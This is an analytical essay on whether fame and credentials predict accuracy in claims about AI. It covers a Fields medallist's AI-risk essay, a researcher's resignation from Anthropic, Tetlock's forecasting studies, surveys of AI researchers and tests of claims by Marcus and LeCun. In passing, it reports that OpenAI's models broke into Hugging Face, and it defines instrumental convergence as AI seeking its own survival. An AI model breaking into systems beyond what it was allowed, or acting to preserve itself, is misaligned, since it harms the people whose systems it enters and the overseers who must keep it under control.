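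The essay reached a wider audience after the medal. Tsimerman announced after the ceremony that he was joining OpenAI, where he planned to work on safety. Cohen (2026) reported the news for the *Wall Street Journal* in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, mentioning the essay and describing it as recent. According to *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), Tsimerman left academia the same day, but Cohen reports that he is only on leave from Toronto.

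*The AI Experts Who Couldn't Predict AI*, a post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, reports that Tsimerman's essay went viral and objects that his medal is irrelevant if the arguments are unconvincing. The blogger also suspects that name recognition got the essay past arXiv's moderators. The medal cannot have helped, because arXiv accepted the essay a year before he won it, but Tsimerman had already won other major prizes and was an established arXiv author.

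The main objection is mostly right. A Fields Medal shows extraordinary skill at proving theorems, but the essay's stories depend on how companies, armies and voters would behave. Those questions are outside Tsimerman's expertise, so he is trespassing in Ballantyne's sense. Critch's earlier work on AI risk is the more relevant credential, though it makes a less striking headline. The medal is still some evidence that Tsimerman reasons carefully, which may be a good reason to read the essay but isn't enough to accept its claims.

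Tsimerman's expertise is more relevant to another of his claims. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and few people are better placed to judge what that would mean. He has stopped taking graduate students because of the uncertainty. The forecast has until July 2028, and it looks far less bold than it did in the summer, after OpenAI's October release and November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The essay is harder to assess. No company yet sells a system that meets its definition of general intelligence, which requires superhuman ability in all essential economic work, but its story was meant as an illustration, so missed dates don't make it a failed forecast.

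This case is useful for studying attention because the argument was public before its author became famous. If few people read the essay in 2025 and many did in August 2026, the quality of the argument cannot explain the change. The medal is the obvious explanation, but other developments that summer could also have drawn readers: OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, AI systems were solving famous problems almost weekly, and Tsimerman's new employer was itself news.

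### A resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had never posted on X before, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*, so he had no established audience.

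More senior people had resigned with similar warnings but reached far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the figures for Leike and Sharma, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives Coxon's.

| Who resigned | Company | Date | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
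| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million in five days |

Paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Hubinger said the company had no plan yet. Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a long-established safety researcher, also supported the warning. Hubinger's reply came about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the posting times encoded in X's post numbers, which was early enough to have helped that post spread.

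But agreement from insiders had not been enough before. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter on slowing AI development, and it drew much less attention. Lichtenberg points instead to a public already angry about data centres. In a recent poll, 64% of Americans said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks that fear attracts attention, and that the attack on Hugging Face and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had made people readier to listen.

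Coxon also had help reaching readers. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo and Lambert both regard this as ordinary media planning. It gave the thread an audience from the start, but it doesn't make the warning less sincere.

Coxon's resignation cost him money, which made it both a better story and better evidence. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited until they vested in November. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning. Shumer, by contrast, sells AI products and ended his advice on choosing models by inviting readers to follow him on X.

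A sacrifice like this shows mainly that the person means what they say. As an invented example, suppose that a researcher who believes in the danger is ten times as likely to resign in this way as one who does not. Suppose also that researchers at AI companies come to believe in the danger 60% of the time if it is real and 40% of the time if it is not. The resignation then multiplies the odds that Coxon is sincere by 10, but it multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only

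$$\frac{0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 1} = \frac{6.4}{4.6} \approx 1.4.$$

The second figure can't exceed 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, however large the sacrifice, because proof that someone holds a belief is no stronger evidence than the belief itself.

Coxon's strongest testimony is therefore about what people at the companies think. He heard them say in private that they were afraid, and Hubinger and others then confirmed it in public. His testimony about irresponsible conduct at Anthropic is weaker. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He reports no decisive observation about whether AI will kill everyone. TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* says that he left because he concluded that progress was speeding up and was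 not under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

His colleagues' support is weaker evidence on this last question than it seems. People at one company share information, training and many conversations, so their opinions are far from independent. Lambert thinks staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, often work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment, and he considers complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he concedes that these researchers have repeatedly forecast AI's abilities better than he could have. Resignations are also a skewed sample of opinion, because employees who feel reassured do not quit and post about it.

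Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The objection is about where people direct their attention, so it could be right even if Coxon is right about the danger.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei's essay, published the day before, had called for slower development without stopping the training of new models. Amodei has a large stake in the company, so his concession is strong evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is real, but it adds no new evidence about the danger.

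### Why viral cases cannot explain virality

These episodes are all known because they spread. Any traits they share, such as fear, an insider's voice or a simple message, may be just as common among claims that nobody noticed.

Suppose, as another invented example, that people with strong credentials publish 1,000 warnings about AI and 10 go viral, while people without them publish 20,000 and 40 go viral. The credentialed warnings are five times as likely to go viral (1% against 0.2%). But four-fifths of the viral warnings come from people without credentials, so anyone who studied only those 50 would think that credentials hardly matter. To compare the rates, they would also need to count the 20,950 warnings that did not go viral.

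Lichtenberg's comparison with Leike and Sharma is better than looking at Coxon alone, because it includes similar warnings that spread less. It shows that a junior researcher could get a hundred million views and that seniority was not enough to get them. But Leike and Sharma also made the news, so the comparison still leaves out people who resigned and reached only a few hundred readers. The three cases also differ in date, colleagues' responses, press planning and public mood, so several explanations fit equally well. A list of every public resignation over safety since 2023, with each person's rank, following and colleagues' replies, would at least allow a test of paddo's explanation.

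Chance may also have played a large part, as it did for the middling songs in Music Lab. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can start simply because of which accounts share a post first, and that it can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. Coxon's 169 million views therefore do not make his claim more credible than Sharma's. Lambert believes nobody, including Coxon, knew beforehand how far the thread would spread, which is a reason to be wary of the explanations people readily offered two days later.

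## Whether credentials and fame predict accuracy about AI

Claims by famous people and eminent scientists might deserve the extra attention they get if these people were right more often than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in politics and economics for about twenty years. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. They could not all be right, so respect alone was a poor guide to which of them to believe.

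### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 experts, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*. Each question offered three possible outcomes, according to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. The experts made 82,361 forecasts in total, or about 290 each, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Some forecasts concerned the expert's own specialty and others subjects the expert knew little about.

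On average, the experts did barely better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance. Tetlock, quoted by Marquette Law School, said that a doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made "virtually no difference". Knowledge helped only up to a point. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock as seeing no reason to think that contributors to top journals read events better than attentive readers of the *New York Times*.

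Tetlock's results were closer to the view that the media want entertainment more than accuracy, so famous pundits could even be worse than obscure ones. The other view he set out in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry* was that pundits who get onto television must have good records, because editors would otherwise have dropped them. Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, summarized the results as "More famous = less accurate".

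Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, so Marquette Law School goes too far in calling fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy. This finding also helps to explain why famous experts were less accurate. Reporters and television bookers like people who make one strong point, and Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. The habits that make someone quotable may therefore also make them a worse forecaster, while fame itself may do no harm to their judgment.

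Tetlock's results are less damning for experts than the headlines suggested. Most of the questions were ones on which informed people disagreed, so the experts got little credit for what they knew and agreed on. They also did much better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. Some knowledge clearly improved accuracy, though further marks of distinction did not. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison for people who comment on AI, so the finding about fame is a reason to be suspicious of AI pundits, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

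### How overconfidence costs points

Researchers usually grade forecasts like these with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

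Before the American election of 2016, according to Tetlock, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave 95% or more. Clinton lost, so their scores were

$$(0.70 - 0)^2 = 0.49$$
$$(0.95 - 0)^2 \approx 0.90.$$

One election cannot show who is the better forecaster, since the overconfident experts would have scored better if Clinton had won. Over many events, suppose that one happens with probability $p$ and a forecaster says $q$. The expected score is

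$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first is a penalty for stating a probability other than the true one, and the second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which nobody can avoid. If two pundits each pick winners correctly 70% of the time, the one who always states 70% confidence averages 0.21 and the one who always states 95% averages 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. An overconfident famous expert can therefore score worse than an obscure colleague without knowing any less.

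### A finding that came from the wrong column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 62 expert predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with 33 by non-experts, and could not tell the two groups apart. The result seemed to confirm that expertise did not help in predicting AI.

In 2016 AI Impacts reported that nobody had made this comparison between experts and non-experts. The spreadsheet Armstrong and Sotala had published had no column for who was an expert. It did have one labelled "expert authority", one of eight categories for how a person had arrived at a prediction. That category seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. Exactly 62 predictions carried the label and 33 did not, the same numbers the paper gave for expert and non-expert predictions, and Sotala agreed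 that someone had probably misread the column.

The supposed non-experts therefore included Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, while the supposed experts included Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and given reasons for only some of them.

Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who made them. The table shows the share of each group's predictions that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away and the share that put it more than 75 years away.

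| Group | 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. This doesn't show that the specialists knew more, because their timelines may have led them to choose the field. Someone who thinks general intelligence is twenty years away has a better reason to work on it than someone who expects it in the next century.

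The false version went uncorrected for about four years, although anyone could have checked the spreadsheet during that time. AI Impacts delayed its post, hoping to redo the analysis properly, but then published without the new analysis to keep more people from relying on the error.

### How wording moves researchers' timelines

AI Impacts also runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports on the 2023 edition, for which the team contacted everyone they could reach who had published the year before in six leading conferences and journals. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded.

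Some respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggest that the second group may have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption.

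A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the probability that machines would reach a milestone by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. For the question about tasks, the first method gave a 50% chance within 34 years and the second gave a 50% chance within 17. The published date of 2047 gives the two methods equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also decide how to turn each person's three answers into a curve and how to merge the curves, so the date depends partly on those choices.

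People seem to have no settled number in mind for a survey to collect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an extreme case from an earlier poll about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when the question asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues mention a similar result among college graduates and think that researchers might be less easily swayed because they are used to numbers.

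In 2023, the researchers thought it would take 22 years for AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. AI did both within three years. Although these respondents knew the technology better than almost anyone, most of them were badly wrong about its progress in mathematics, the subject closest to their own.

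### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance

The claim that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity comes from the 2022 edition of the survey, and it was repeated much more widely than any of the survey's forecast dates. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) documents its use in a popular talk by the campaigner Tristan Harris and in an article by the physicist Max Tegmark in *Time*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* that over 700 academics were behind it. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered this question, and 81 of them gave a probability of 10% or more.

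The question asked about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and it counted permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer was 10%, but it was 5% among another 149 people who were asked about AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end badly, so the narrower question should have drawn the lower number. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent was inconsistent, but the line depends on quoting the version with the higher answer. The 2023 survey had much larger samples and gave the same two medians.

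Sundin's main objection, that only 4% of the 4,271 people invited had answered the question, is also mistaken. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, to keep the survey short. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. A random subset of respondents gives a less precise estimate than the full group but no more biased a one, so the relevant response rate is the 17% who took the survey.

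A 17% response rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. The share of all those invited who would answer 10% or more could be as low as 9%, if every nonrespondent would have answered below 10%, or as high as 91%, if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible. The invitation did not mention risk, and in 2023 the respondents who had given the subject little thought, and so had no obvious reason to take part out of concern, had the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is a good reply to people who suspect that worried researchers produced the result, but it doesn't show what the nonrespondents think.

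A fair version of the claim would be that in 2023, between 41% and 51% of the researchers who answered, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That is close to the original but less striking. The survey could also have supported an optimistic slogan, since Sundin adds up the average probabilities for good and extremely good outcomes in 2022 and gets "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" Headlines about the 2023 results switched to the 5% median, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, as if researchers shared that view, although many had answered far higher or far lower.

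People who publish in machine learning have not necessarily studied the arguments about catastrophe. Field also asked the 111 AI researchers and graduate students in the survey about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. In the survey's table, 37% knew at least a little about it, and the other 63% had at most heard of the term. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, which does not fit the table.) The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Ignorance may have made them complacent, but they may also have avoided reading about the subject because they thought it was silly.

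### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments can test whether experts' beliefs are accurate, which surveys only record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments about world politics) to make forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known.

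Four of these concerned AI. Three were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. It did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

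| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

When these predictions are scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that results from answering 50% every time. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists did so by less.

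The AI specialists' advantage might have come from knowledge or merely from enthusiasm, and the climate questions suggest that enthusiasm played some part. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The real figure was $7.50. The specialists' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was nearly twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high. In both fields the specialists forecast faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which put them closer to the outcome on AI and further from it on clean energy. Four questions about one period of rapid progress are too few to tell whether the AI specialists had seen something that others missed.

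Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the small gap between them was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. But individual specialists and superforecasters could not beat a formula that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, though it still did not beat the formula. A journalist who wants to know where AI will be next year could reasonably extend the current trend, and would probably get a better forecast by averaging many informed guesses than by asking the most eminent person available.

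Superforecasters have the credential that Goldman valued most, a track record, and it is a sign of skill on ordinary questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of top forecasters. A record in geopolitics is evidently a weaker guide to accuracy on AI benchmarks. Forecasters of world politics are usually right to expect things to stay roughly as they are, but the same habit makes their forecasts too low when test scores double in a year.

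### A panel that keeps having to revise

The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since the summer of 2025. *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, such as computer scientists, industry staff, economists and think-tank researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In a survey round that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists forecast the length of the longest software task, as measured by METR, that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The highest figure at that point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3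 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original estimate of the trend. At METR's later estimate of 3.6 months, 1.5 hours would grow to about 7.5 hours by December. All three groups expected much the same growth, so the experts' specialist knowledge made almost no difference here.

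Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, on a ten-point scale. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In 2022 superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did, so the group that looks more cautious now may not be the more cautious one in a few years.

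Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while AI experts came somewhat closer. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, includes some of his own misses. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

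The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI's models solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had expected it. He is neither a mathematician nor a forecaster with a published record, and one correct prediction is not enough to show that he can predict such things reliably.

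Leaders of AI companies do fairly well in Todd's comparison. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been about right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. It grades four of its five settled forecasts as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's, from March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. According to Infobae (October 2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's own code in September 2026, 18 months after Amodei's forecast. That is just within Todd's range, if one company's code counts. The Ledger's yes-or-no grades don't distinguish a forecast that was a year early from one that was wrong altogether, and it picks the most prominent predictions, which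 are probably bolder than average.

LEAP's first report also worded one result incorrectly. Panellists were asked to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of progress, but the report presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. If everyone were certain that 28% of the panel would choose "slow progress" and the rest would choose something faster, the report would have shown a 28% chance of an outcome that nobody expected the panel as a whole to choose. After critics pointed this out, the Institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

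### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known failed forecast by an AI pioneer. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger lists this as a miss. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

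Hinton's forecast had a technical part, about how well neural networks would read scans, and an economic part, about how many radiologists the world would need. He was one of the people best qualified to judge the technical part, and it has held up better, since software did become very good at finding particular abnormalities in images. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

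The second part of the forecast does not follow from the first. Suppose radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans and the rest talking to doctors and patients, performing procedures and supervising. If AI halves the reading time, each radiologist saves 20% of the working day, and a hospital could employ a fifth fewer radiologists. But if faster and cheaper readings lead doctors to order 25% more scans, with the other work growing in step, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. The outcome depends on medical practice, insurance, regulation and demand, so this part of the forecast was epistemic trespassing in Ballantyne's sense.

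One well-known wrong prediction does not make Hinton a bad forecaster. People remember it partly because he is famous, and they would have forgotten the same kind of prediction from an unknown researcher.

### Near questions and distant ones

People who follow AI have predicted the answers to short-term technical questions better than Tetlock's results and the surveys might suggest. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, they forecast AI's benchmark scores for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. It was fairly close on two other benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The same forecasters did less well on questions further from the technology. They underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public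 would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

This partly conflicts with Todd's verdict that almost everyone was too slow. The difference probably comes from how far ahead people were looking. An error in the assumed growth rate compounds, so it matters far more over several years than over one. If capability doubles every four months and a forecaster assumes seven, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and about 14 after three.

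These forecasters had also chosen to take part, and many had no formal standing in AI. Their success shows that following the field closely helps, but it doesn't show that credentials do. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, argues that no job or degree makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive, because the question draws on economics, history and statistics as well as computer science. He compares relying on AI researchers alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The researchers know part of the answer, but building a technology is different from predicting its course. Grace and colleagues similarly consider their own respondents among the best placed to make educated guesses, but not unusually skilled at forecasting.

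People with some knowledge of a subject clearly forecast better than people with none, as the results for Tetlock's undergraduates and for the public in the 2022 tournament both show. Above that level, people with more senior posts or better-known names have not reliably been more accurate. AI specialists probably do have an edge on technical questions a year or two ahead, though the hydrogen forecasts suggest this edge may partly be optimism that happened to be right.

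A forecaster's good record on near-term questions is little help in judging their forecasts about the most distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants in its 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the questions settled so far, then compared their forecasts of catastrophes by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw, from AI or anything else. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists gave it 9%.

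## How researchers test single claims by prominent critics

Most claims by well-known critics of AI lack the date and scoring rule that a forecasting tournament question has, so anyone who wants to check one has to devise a test first. People have rerun critics' examples on newer models, argued about the theory behind the claims, and made bets. Gary Marcus has probably faced more of these tests than any other critic.

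### What Marcus claims

Marcus has a doctorate in cognitive science from MIT and is a professor emeritus at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and later co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI. He now writes the newsletter *Marcus on AI*. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he also mentions six books, testimony to the US Senate and public criticism of neural networks since 1992. This record is a good reason to listen to him on how machine learning differs from human learning, but it is less relevant to some of the questions reporters now ask him. In October 2026, for example, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported Marcus's view that AI companies should not be left to police themselves.

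In March 2022 Marcus published an essay in *Nautilus* called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Developers had found that language models got steadily better at predicting the next word as they grew. Marcus argued that this was only an observed pattern, which might not last, and that better prediction does not necessarily mean better understanding or fewer falsehoods.

Marcus's deeper reason goes back to the 1990s, when he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, the network answered 1110. A person would have seen the rule, "copy every digit", and applied it to any number. Today's language models use the same machinery at every position in a text, so they are much less prone to that mistake, but the worry still applies in a more general form. If a model only approximates a rule, more training data will push its mistakes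 into rarer cases without removing them, and users can't tell in advance which cases those are. Marcus therefore favours neurosymbolic hybrids.

This argument is stronger than its critics often acknowledge, because it predicts impressive progress alongside odd failures, and language models have shown both since 2022. But it is also hard to refute, because new successes and new failures both seem to fit it.

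Some critics have tested a view that Marcus doesn't hold. The journalist Casey Newton associated him with the idea that language models are a folly and will soon disappear. Marcus replied that he expects artificial general intelligence to arrive, though not soon, with language models as one part of it.

If Marcus's 2022 "wall" claim meant that deep learning would stop improving, it was wrong. Todd lists four drivers of progress (initial training on large datasets, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, and software that lets models act as agents) and finds that all four have kept working. Marcus has also described the claim more narrowly, as a claim that more training data alone would not fix made-up answers and bad reasoning. This version is harder to test because developers changed their methods while they added data. Leading models still make things up, which is at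 least consistent with the narrower claim.

### Asking the same questions again

In January 2020 Marcus published simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could later answer most of them. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then published problems that GPT-3 failed, and GPT-4 could solve most of those. In February 2025 Marcus posted a new set of failures, and a week later a writer on LessWrong reran them.

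Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their population, area and median household income. The free version, which used GPT-4o, left out many states. The writer gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model that came with a $20 monthly subscription, and it listed all 50. It also added a population density column without trouble. Marcus had then asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces, but the writer was losing patience and tested only the American states.

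The rerun showed that Marcus had presented failures of an older model as failures of AI. The writer had not checked every figure in o1's table and expected some to be wrong, so the rerun did not show that the table was correct.

Rerunning a critic's published examples can also suggest improvement where there is none. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are random. A critic asks 75 questions and publishes the 15 it got wrong. If someone asks the same model those 15 questions again, it will get about 12 right. A fair rerun therefore has to test the old model as well as the new one.

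The critic's own method has the opposite weakness. If a model fails only 1% of the time, someone who tries 300 questions will find at least one failure with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

A list of failures doesn't show how often a model fails unless the critic also reports how many questions it got right. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that he and Davis would find many mistakes in GPT-4's reasoning within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

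Marcus objects that researchers who rerun his examples confuse a specific example with a general class of errors. Once he publishes a question, it may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then answer it without being any better at similar ones. He wrote in late 2024 that the weaknesses he and Davis had found in causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning all remained, even if models now passed the published examples. The objection is sound, and researchers can address it by testing models on new, unpublished questions of the same kind.

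Open problems in mathematics are the extreme case of this, because there is no known answer for a model to memorize. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. This result makes it hard to maintain that language models as a class are bad at mathematical reasoning, though a model that proves a great theorem may still get an easy question wrong.

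Marcus had already turned to a different objection in October. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI's new system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or might only combine Lean with artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. His complaint that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its method was fair, since Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used. But doubting that an ability will carry over to other subjects is a much weaker claim than denying that models have it.

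### LeCun's moving table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made a bolder claim of this kind. In January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. The following year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this example.

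That refutes the claim and also counts against LeCun's reason for it. People write about cups sliding off trays and luggage shifting in cars, and a model can evidently work out a good deal about physics from such remarks. However, the interview was itself a text that explained what happens to the object. A better test would use variations that LeCun did not mention, such as a ball on a trolley that stops suddenly or a tablecloth pulled from under a vase.

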